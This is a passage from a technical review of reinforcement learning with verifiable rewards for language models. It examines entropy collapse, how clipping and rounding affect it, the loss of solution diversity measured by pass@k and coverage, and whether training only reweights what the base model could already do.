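The main difference is the upper clipping limit, which Wang and colleagues set at 0.28 (clip-higher), while Cui and colleagues saw the collapse with 0.2. *Sparse but Critical* compares two DAPO runs that differ only in this limit. At the positions where training had changed the model most, the trained model's entropy was mostly low with a limit of 0.2 and higher with 0.28. The paper connects this to entropy over whole runs, which collapses under the standard limit of 0.2 and climbs steadily under clip-higher.

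The clipping experiments by Jin and colleagues fit this explanation, since entropy collapsed with the standard limit of 0.2 and rose with the clip-higher limit of 0.28. Taking more gradient steps per batch sped up the change with either limit. Both observations therefore hold for the recipes that produced them, but not for RLVR in general.

### Updates, data and rounding

Taking more steps per batch makes training less on-policy, because after the first step the model learns from answers that a slightly older version of itself wrote. Under the standard clipping limits, Jin and colleagues found that final entropy was 0.118 nats with one step per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. The extra steps raised the reward on the training problems. But between one step and four, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points and pass@64 fell by 3.1 points, which suggests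 some overfitting.

Entropy also depends on how varied the training problems are. Jin and colleagues trained on subsets of about 17,000 mathematics problems, chosen either at random or by a clustering method meant to yield more similar problems. Entropy ended lower with smaller subsets. It also ended lower with clustered subsets than with random ones of the same size, except at 5,031 problems. The equal-size comparison is better evidence about variety, because a model that trains on fewer problems may also see each of them more often. Low entropy did not necessarily mean poor results, since a model trained on a clustered subset of 616 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

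Even the number format can lower entropy. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before calculating the probability ratio that clipping acts on. A token with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6, and bfloat16 values near that number are 0.031 apart, so the calculated ratio can be wrong by about 3%. For a token with probability 0.9, the spacing is only 0.0005, so the rounding mostly affects rare tokens.

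*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* proves that this rounding makes the ratio too large on average. In its measurements, more tokens reached the upper clipping limit and fewer reached the lower one than with full precision. As a result, rare tokens in correct answers stop gaining probability sooner and those in wrong answers lose more of it, which is the opposite of clip-higher's effect. Keeping the model's outputs in full precision removes the problem. Two teams using the same published settings could therefore see different entropy curves because their software differs.

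### Diversity and calibration

In experiments by Jin and colleagues, lower entropy was accompanied by less varied answers and a kind of overconfidence. GRPO raised the average log-probability per token of both correct and wrong answers, and it shrank the margin by which correct answers had scored higher before training. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the collapse, made this worse, and a positive one made it milder. Jin and colleagues call this miscalibration, though their measure is narrower than the term's usual meaning, which is that a model's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. In practice, the model's own probabilities are less useful for picking out its correct answers after a collapse.

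Their results for 19 variants of training suggest that a collapsed model loses little accuracy when it answers once, but more when it has many attempts. Final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88 nats, yet average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks varied by only 3.4 points, and every variant gained at least 21.8 points over the base model. The four runs that ended below 0.02 nats were, on average, only 0.1 points less accurate than the other fifteen, but their average pass@64 was 3.7 points lower. The size of that pass@64 gap is uncertain because a single AIME problem moves the average by 0.67 points and each variant was trained only once.

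The rank correlations that Jin and colleagues report between entropy and performance show a similar pattern. On the five mathematics benchmarks, entropy's correlation with average accuracy ranged from −0.15 to 0.42, while its correlation with pass@64 was always positive, from 0.13 to 0.59. The exception was LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where models with lower entropy did much better (a correlation of −0.89), although all the models had trained only on mathematics. With 64 attempts, the correlation shrank to −0.19, so the low-entropy models were mostly more reliable and did not solve many additional problems.

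How entropy changes during training may matter more than its final value. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* adds up the entropy over all steps before a checkpoint and finds that this total correlates with test accuracy. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because the total can only grow during a run and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would correlate even if entropy had no effect.

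A comparison between algorithms in the same study is more convincing. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, algorithms that collapsed the entropy of Qwen3-8B early did significantly worse than those that kept it steady. When entropy differed only in the last steps, performance was nearly the same. This makes sense if entropy helps the model find good answers to learn from, since losing the remaining entropy would do less harm once the model has learned from them.

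### Six training objectives

Yu and colleagues make the broadest case against judging a run by its entropy level. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six objectives: GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to entropy) and GTPO (which limits the entropy growth caused by wrong answers). Within each model size, they changed only the objective.

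The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy, and the best method varied with model size and benchmark. For the 3B model, Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks. For the 7B model, KL-Cov had the highest average but the lowest accuracy on MATH-500. With GTPO, entropy fell close to zero within the first quarter of training, but the 3B model still solved 61% of the MATH-500 problems and the 7B model solved 71%, which were 2.8 and 0.8 points below their scores with GRPO.

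GTPO shows that a model with almost no entropy need not perform badly. The evidence that entropy has no consistent relationship with accuracy is weaker, because each run used a single seed and the benchmarks were small. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH-500, the standard error of a score near 65% is about 2 points, and all six methods scored within 4.4 points of each other on the 3B model. Noise could therefore have changed the methods' ranking even if entropy does affect accuracy. Both models are also small and from the same family, while Cui and colleagues found their largest gains from preserving entropy at 32B.

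The test also favors GTPO. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which uses only the policy's first choices, so a policy that has lost all its alternatives scores no worse as long as those choices are good. With 64 attempts, GTPO scored lowest at both sizes, 7.4 points below GRPO for the 3B model and 3.4 points below for the 7B model. This agrees with the pattern in the 19 variants.

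Preserving entropy did not guarantee stable training either. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the MATH-500 accuracy of the 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. Its answers ran into the length limit, and the share with a boxed final result dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero. In most updates around the time of the failure, the rewards did not vary, so the model got little signal to help it recover. Someone watching only the entropy curve could have missed the cause, which showed in the answer lengths and the missing boxes.

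### Entropy in correct and wrong answers

Yu and colleagues argue that entropy predicts accuracy poorly because it mixes two groups of answers. Let $p_+$ be the share of answers that the checking program accepts and $p_-$ the share it rejects. Policy entropy is then a weighted average of the token entropy in each group:

$$\mathcal{H} = p_+\,\mathcal{H}_+ + p_-\,\mathcal{H}_-$$

Suppose that correct answers average 0.2 nats of entropy, wrong answers average 0.5, and the model is right 40% of the time. Policy entropy is then 0.38 nats. If training raises the success rate to 80% without changing the average entropy of either group, policy entropy falls by almost a third, to 0.26 nats, only because the model makes fewer mistakes.

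This requires wrong answers to have higher entropy, and they did in all 12 trained models. But the correct and wrong answers did not cover the same problems, since hard problems produce mostly wrong answers. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for each model on the 40 to 57 problems where it had given at least eight correct and eight wrong answers. Wrong answers still had higher entropy in all 12 models, and in 10 of them the confidence interval excluded equality. The other two were the GTPO models, which had little entropy left in either correct or wrong answers.

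A fall in entropy could be a good sign early in a training run and a bad one later. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divided training into a stage of rapid improvement and a plateau. During the first stage, entropy fell in wrong answers as the model learned effective patterns of reasoning. On the plateau, learning depended more on high-entropy tokens in low-perplexity answers and near the end of answers.

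*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) tests the distinction by separately adjusting the updates from correct and wrong answers while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-4B. Adjusting the updates from correct answers raised entropy and accuracy, while adjusting those from wrong answers lowered entropy and still improved accuracy. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy, as in the experiments by Cui and colleagues. The paper calls the entropy gained in the first case productive and the entropy lost in the second noisy. But these labels depend on how accuracy changed afterward, so researchers can't assign them from an entropy curve alone during training.

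Recording entropy separately for correct and wrong answers would reveal when it falls only because the model makes fewer mistakes. This is easy to do, since the checking program has already sorted the answers. A fall within the correct answers could still mean that the model has settled on one way of phrasing each solution, or that it has stopped using some of the methods that worked.

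## How many solutions survive training

Repeated sampling is a more direct test than entropy of whether training has narrowed a model's range of solutions, because entropy also falls when a model settles on one wording. Researchers sample many answers to each problem, then count how many problems the model solves at least once (pass@k) or how many distinct valid solutions appear (solution coverage). A model that solves each problem in only one way has perfect pass@k but low coverage.

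### When the curves cross

Yue and colleagues started the debate by comparing Qwen2.5 and Llama base models with versions trained by RLVR. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On all six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. Base models also overtook the trained ones at high $k$ on programming problems and on mathematics problems with images.

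To follow the change over time, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In these experiments, most of the narrowing happened after accuracy had nearly leveled off. The first 150 steps produced 82% of the gain in pass@1 but only 15% of the loss in pass@256. On MATH-500, pass@256 rose by a point before it fell. In a comparison of six training algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the 821 problems, and all six did on MATH-500.

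The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models didn't. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its SimpleRL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

To test whether lost randomness explains the crossing, Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the loss. Raising the temperature doesn't change how the model ranks tokens by probability, so it cannot undo a change in which openings or steps the model prefers.

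### Lucky guesses

Lucky guesses could explain these results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. If base models guess more widely than trained ones, the curves could cross even if the base models reason no better.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses that reached correct answers on problems a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could guess without writing out reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. These samples are small, but they give no sign that guessing favors the base model. Guessing is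 also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guess would rarely pass a full set of tests.

The objection is still serious at larger $k$, and checking a few hard problems does not correct the whole curve. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, note that some evaluations that also grade the reasoning show an expansion after RLVR.

### Problems gained and lost

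Another reply is that most training runs are too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers argued that prolonged training can expand what a model solves, especially where the base model is weak. They added several safeguards against entropy collapse to GRPO, including separate clipping limits, dynamic sampling and a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced.

Four of the ProRL researchers later helped test its models in a study that reached a less favorable conclusion. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight trained models with their starting models problem by problem, using between 256 and 16,384 attempts. This comparison shows losses that an average score hides when gains on other problems offset them. The second version of ProRL's 1.5B model solved 48 problems that its starting model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that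 the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

All eight trained models lost more problems than they gained. Sampling the same model twice would also produce gains and losses on problems it rarely solves, but in about equal numbers. Chance could explain the result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which gained 16 problems and lost 23, but not for ProRL.

The gains support part of the ProRL argument, since 39 of the 48 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of the model stayed ahead of its starting model at every number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-coloring task, it answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt and the starting model answered 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the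 starting model scored 40%.

Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run from the same 1.5B starting model. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On the AIME 2025 and Minerva problems, coverage rose above its initial level at some checkpoints but ended below it. Longer training did not help in this run, though ProRL's recipe differs in more than training length.

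*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems at or beyond a model's limits, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore expand coverage, but the new methods may have come from the teacher.

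### More varied tokens, less varied answers

Wu and colleagues also measured how varied the final answers were by sampling 32 responses per problem, grouping them by final answer and calculating the entropy across the groups. For ProRL, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. For DAPO's 32B model, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from 1.61 to 0.61. A model's next-token predictions can thus become more spread out while its final answers become less varied.

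Lower answer entropy partly reflects improvement, because a model that is right more often repeats the right answer more often. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which used 256 responses per question, found that entropy fell even on questions the base model almost never solved. On those questions, the trained model often concentrated its responses on a wrong answer, which makes an occasional correct one less likely.

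### Listing every solution

For most mathematics problems, nobody knows how many valid solutions exist. Zhou and Li avoided this by using Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A program can list every solution, treating reordered sums and products as the same.

They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, one can write 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or 4 × 9 − (7 + 5), and both begin with "4 ×". The chance of solving problem $x$ through opening $b$ is then a product of two factors:

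$$\pi(\text{solve via } b \mid x) = \underbrace{\pi(b \mid x)}_{\text{access}} \cdot \underbrace{\pi(\text{valid completion} \mid x, b)}_{\text{execution}}$$

A solution can disappear because the model no longer starts it or can no longer finish it, and pass@k cannot show which.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new problems at several checkpoints.

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
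|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage rose from 0.097 to 0.337 and then fell to 0.111, slightly above the base model's level. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format, so some of the early rise probably reflects learning how to present an answer. Zhou and Li therefore measure the narrowing from step 50 instead of from the base model. This makes the narrowing look larger, but it better separates changes in the range of solutions from changes in formatting.

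Coverage fell even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, from 0.564 to 0.286. The model solved another 33 problems at step 50 but none of them at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts. However, none of the final model's answers to those 33 problems had a valid format, which may explain some of these failures.

Similarly, in a public series of checkpoints from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 between steps 25 and 450, while coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

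### Where the solutions disappear

To find where in a solution the loss occurred, Zhou and Li used an early and a late checkpoint to score the same valid solutions, which the solver had written. Under PPO, the log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token before the first operation and by 0.28 after it, a 16-fold difference. Under GRPO, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71, an 11-fold difference. This fits *Sparse but Critical*, which found that divergence between base and trained models peaks early.

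The per-token ratio overstates how much of the total change lies in the opening, because the opening is short. Over a whole solution in the PPO run, the log-probability fell by 8.5 nats before the first operation and 3.1 nats after it, so about a quarter of the drop came after the first operation. The trained model may also have become less likely to use the solver's wording, which would lower the scores even if the model still used the same opening.

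A second experiment tested whether the model could complete a solution when given its opening. The researchers chose up to two openings per problem, added a line such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. At step 275, this raised the rate of valid solutions through the chosen opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Random continuations from these openings would succeed about 7% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the result.

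The twelvefold rise is less dramatic than it looks, partly because without a supplied opening, a solution counted only if the model chose the right opening itself. The prompt in this test also made the task harder. The model found any valid solution in only 6% of its attempts, compared with its ordinary pass@1 of 0.285. In the GRPO run, supplying the opening raised success through that opening from 0.104 to 0.188 but lowered the chance of finding any valid solution from 0.434 to 0.354. The model could still use other openings, though less well than its preferred ones.

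A comparison over time is stronger evidence that the ability to carry out solutions survived training. Given the same openings, the PPO model's success rate rose by 0.107 between steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li also found 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these openings, the step-275 model succeeded 53% of the time and the step-50 model 48%. On a broader set of 276 unused openings from other problems, success averaged only 8.7%.

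So the model got better at carrying out solutions but lost access to many of them. Zhou and Li estimate that better execution accounts for 65.5% of the change in the chance of solving a problem between steps 50 and 275, and that a different choice of openings accounts for the other 34.5%.

### Why rare openings keep getting rarer

Neither PPO nor GRPO gives a correct answer extra credit for using an unusual method, and an opening that gains an early lead, even by accident, tends to extend it. As with single tokens, the policy gradient pushes an opening's logit in proportion to the opening's current probability. Two equally successful openings with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 therefore get pushes that differ by a factor of 50. The rare opening also gives training few correct examples. If it succeeds half the time, a group of 16 answers has only a 7.7% chance of containing one.

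If training mainly reduces the model's access to solutions, restoring its earlier choices should bring some of them back. Zhou and Li tested this on 100 problems, with 64 attempts each. They averaged the weights of layers 20 to 28 between steps 50 and 275 and left the other layers as they were at step 275. Coverage rose from 0.111 to 0.152, or 37%, with no measurable loss of pass@1. Coverage reached only 0.125 when they asked the model for a different method, and 0.127 when they raised the temperature to 1.0.

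Drawing half the attempts from each checkpoint raised coverage the most, to 0.211, but pass@1 fell from 0.278 to 0.161. The weight average avoids this drop but recovers only part of the lost range. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the opening, because changed weights affect every token.

### Fewer methods for the same problems

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each answer as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with their SimpleRL versions on six benchmarks. The SimpleRL models varied less in their first calculation but solved about as many problems within 64 attempts (pass@64). For the 7B model, the entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats, while pass@64 went from 0.754 to 0.760. For the 14B model, the entropy fell from 1.21 to 0.71 nats and pass@64 stayed at 0.774.

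One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has left now. The 7B base model worked backward from the remaining cookies in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The SimpleRL version never did so in 64 attempts, and 53 of its answers set up the same equation. Pass@64 was perfect for both models, so it could not show the loss of the backward method.

Yu and colleagues counted strategies more directly. A language model grouped correct answers that used the same core strategy, and people checked a sample of the groupings. For each problem, the researchers converted the entropy of the groups into an effective number of strategies. Across their six training objectives, the trained 3B models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of the base model's effective number, and the 7B models kept 85.9% to 96.2%.

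The effective number of strategies cannot fall below one, so even a complete collapse can look like a small loss. If the base model starts with 1.2 effective strategies, for example, a complete collapse still leaves 83% of that number. The GTPO models, whose entropy was almost zero, retained 84% and 86%, which suggests that many problems had little variety to lose.

Models that retained more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 for the six 3B models and 1.00 for five 7B models. This evidence is only suggestive because each method had one training run. Two of the researchers behind this comparison also developed EP-GRPO, the method that retained the most strategies.

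Programs can replace this judgment on suitable tasks. For ModeBench, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, chose five kinds of task where a program can check an answer and identify which solution it represents. If a share $q_c$ of the correct answers uses solution $c$, their measure of diversity is

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

This is the chance that two correct answers differ. It has the same form as a token's fork probability but applies to whole solutions. Unlike the number of distinct correct answers in a sample, it does not rise merely because the model is right more often.

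Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning objectives on each kind of task, with five runs per combination. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python tasks, the model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterward.

Some of these solutions differ in their final output rather than in their reasoning. For example, two valid colorings of a graph count as different even if the model found both by the same procedure. The result is therefore good evidence that training concentrates probability on fewer correct outputs, but weaker evidence that the model loses ways of reasoning.

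More sampling may not recover the missing outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 128 graph problems at one level in all eight attempts, but it produced an average of only 1.16 different colorings per problem. Too little is public about this model's training to attribute the concentration to RLVR.

### Is narrowing inevitable?

Narrowing is common in these experiments but does not look inevitable. It happens because the model learns mostly from solutions it already samples often, and researchers can change that.

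D'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the model found during training. Alongside the usual updates, they trained the model on all the stored solutions with equal weight, regardless of how often it had found each one. Across three model sizes and five kinds of task, this improved both accuracy and diversity over the same training without the stored solutions. The method preserves only solutions the model has found at least once, and it requires a program that can tell different solutions apart.

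Evolution strategies change the update itself. This method adds random noise to the model's weights to make many slightly different copies, scores each copy's answers and moves the original toward the better copies. With noise vectors $\epsilon_i$ and standardized scores $z_i$, one update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. The update never directly raises the probability of a particular sampled token. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal compute in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They trained the first three models in the table on GSM8K and evaluated them on six tasks. They trained the last model on harder mathematics problems and evaluated it on four mathematics tests. The figures are average changes from the starting model, in percentage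 points.

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@32 | Evolution, pass@1 | Evolution, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | +1.9 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +3.0 | −1.6 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.9 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +5.2 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +1.5 |

Evolution strategies gave higher pass@32 than GRPO for all four models, but lower pass@1. The 7B model gained almost no coverage and lost a little accuracy. Part of the difference may be because evolution strategies had not trained the models as far. In the Countdown runs, early checkpoints also combined modest accuracy with wide coverage, so a fairer test would compare the two methods at equal pass@1.

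The starting model and the stages before RLVR may matter too. Zhou and Li examined the three published stages of OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better of two answers, and finally RLVR. From the first stage to the last, pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613 and pass@64 from 0.781 to 0.828. The entropy of the first calculation rose from 1.19 to 1.27 after DPO, then fell to 1.14 after RLVR. The final model therefore had only slightly less early variety than the supervised fine-tuned model, and it solved more problems. OLMo-3 differs from the SimpleRL models in its pretraining, data and training recipe, so this comparison cannot identify what preserved the variety.

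Zhou and Li also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown solutions written by the solver. Training on up to four varied solutions per problem gave a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333, while the late GRPO model had a coverage of 0.268 and a pass@1 of 0.429. Training on only one solution per problem gave a coverage of 0.471 and a pass@1 of 0.120, almost exactly the same as the GRPO run at step 25. This suggests that the variety of the examples mattered more than the use of supervised training.

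They then trained the four-solution model with GRPO for 500 more steps, and its policy entropy fell to an average of 0.085 nats over the last 100 updates. They did not report the model's final coverage, so some of the solutions may have survived. But the low entropy suggests that starting with varied solutions is not enough to stop ordinary GRPO from concentrating on a few of them.

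## Does this show that reinforcement learning only reweights existing behavior?

The token-level studies suggest an argument for the reweighting view:

1. Training substantially changes the next-token distribution at only a minority of positions.
2. At most of those positions, the trained model's preferred token was already among the base model's likeliest candidates.
3. Those choices carry most of the gain, because inserting them into the base model's answers raises its accuracy to about the trained model's level.
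4. Training therefore makes existing behaviors more or less likely and creates no new ones.

*Sparse but Critical* reaches a similar conclusion, that training refines a few local choices and so steers the model toward lines of reasoning it could already reach. The three premises hold fairly well for the models tested. Whether the conclusion follows depends on what counts as an existing behavior, and there are at least three possible claims:

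- **No new tokens.** At each position, the trained model picks from tokens that were already plausible there.
- **No new solutions.** The base model would also produce every complete solution that the trained model finds, given a reasonable number of attempts.
- **No new reliable abilities.** The base model could do dependably whatever the trained model does dependably.

The premises concern single tokens, so they directly support only the claim about tokens. That claim is weak because it could hold even for an original proof, where every word can be a plausible continuation of the words before it. The claim about reliable abilities initially looks false, because training greatly raises single-attempt accuracy. Defending it requires showing that the base model could become equally reliable without training, for example through a better sampling method.

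### From token choices to whole answers

Suppose an answer contains 30 forks, and training raises the probability of the preferred choice at each from 0.4 to 0.9. The probability of making all 30 preferred choices changes from

$$0.4^{30} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-12} \quad \text{to} \quad 0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

All three premises can be true here. In a 1,000-token answer, training changed only 3% of positions, and every token it favored was already a strong candidate for the base model. Yet the base model would need almost a trillion attempts, on average, to produce this path once, while the trained model needs about 24.

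A defender of the reweighting view can reply that many paths reach the same answer, so the probability of one path can greatly understate what the base model can do. Suppose that at each fork the base model gives probability 0.4 to the preferred token, 0.55 to other tokens that work equally well, and 0.05 to mistakes. Over 30 forks, it avoids every mistake with probability $0.95^{30}$, or 21%, although the path of preferred tokens has a probability of only about $10^{-12}$.

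The answer depends on how many choices have no acceptable substitute. For the table, we assume that the model must get a given number of these choices right, each with probability 0.4 before training and 0.9 after.

| Choices that must all be right | Base model, one attempt | Base model, at least once in 1,024 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | over 99.9% | 59% |
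| 10 | 0.01% | 10% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.000001% | 0.001% | 12% |
| 30 | 0.0000000001% | 0.0000001% | 4% |

The change at each token is the same in every row. When a solution depends on five necessary choices, the base model can already find it, and training only makes it more reliable. With 20 or 30, training produces a solution that the base model would, in practice, never reach. Token-level comparisons can't distinguish these cases. The pass@k results suggest that most problems in the usual mathematics benchmarks resemble the top rows, because base models given hundreds of attempts solve nearly all the problems that trained models solve.

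Training on final answers also can't reach a solution from the bottom row directly, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers are wrong. It would have to work in stages, for instance by first training some of the choices on easier problems.

### Why support needs a sampling budget

A base model gives a positive probability to every finite text, including a correct proof of any theorem that has one. This is because the softmax turns every finite logit into a positive probability, and a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reweighting view is sometimes stated as the claim that the trained model stays within the base model's support, meaning the set of texts with probability above zero. Taken literally, that claim excludes no texts. Top-p sampling does give many texts zero probability, but which texts it excludes depends on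 a setting of the sampler.

The mathematics of training with a KL penalty has the same problem. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, start from a standard result about the best possible policy for a reward $R$ and a penalty coefficient $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is strictly a reweighting. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while the correct answers' probabilities relative to one another stay the same. But with $\beta = 0.001$, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the factor is about $10^{434}$. That would turn a success rate of one in a trillion into near certainty, so limiting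 training to reweighting would set no practical limit on what the model could learn to do.

Actual training doesn't reach this ideal policy. It uses a limited number of samples, so it misses very rare solutions. It also changes the proportions among correct answers, as the loss of solution coverage on Countdown showed.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore replaces support with effective support, which includes only the complete solutions a model produces often enough to be found with a feasible number of samples. Which solutions qualify depends on the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the problems. A claim that training created a new solution then means something specific, such as "the base model did not produce it in 128 attempts per problem at this temperature".

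### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, a sampler that sharpens it directly should do as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this without any training. They raise the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescale:

$$p_{\text{power}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 4$, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

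Lowering the temperature gives a different result from the power distribution because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose opening A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each, for a total of 0.6. At a temperature of 1/4, the openings have weights $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are $0.4^4$ and $3 \times 0.2^4$, so it picks A 84% of the time. The power distribution favors openings that lead to at least one highly probable answer, even if the opening itself is less likely.

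Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version $y'$ in place of the old version $y$ with probability

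$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}\; q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^{\alpha}\; q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$. After ten such proposals, the model writes the next block. The procedure uses only the base model's own probabilities and never checks whether an answer is correct.

The table shows the gains, in percentage points, over ordinary sampling from each starting model. Karan and Du compared their method with GRPO models trained on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

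| Starting model | Test | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | +19.4 | +25.2 | +28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | +18.3 | +24.4 | +20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | +13.0 | +20.8 | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | +19.5 | +29.3 | +23.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | +7.8 | +10.8 | +0.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | +37.2 | +51.9 | −7.9 |

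For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and beat GRPO on programming. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, it also solved more problems than GRPO when both had several attempts, and it matched the base model at the largest numbers of attempts. This is the best evidence that a base model already contains much of the reliability that training brings out. The Phi results add little, because GRPO training on mathematics hardly improved that model's mathematics.

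Power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for answers of 679 tokens, the average length on MATH-500. With a fixed block size, the total number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length. This extra computation is needed for every answer, whereas training requires a lot of computation only once.

Low temperature alone accounts for much of the gain, 19.4 of the 25.2 points in the first row. Power sampling added another 3.0 to 7.8 points on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found similar increments over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. In their comparison, power sampling raised MATH-500 accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. So the two studies disagree more about which baseline to use than about how much power sampling helps.

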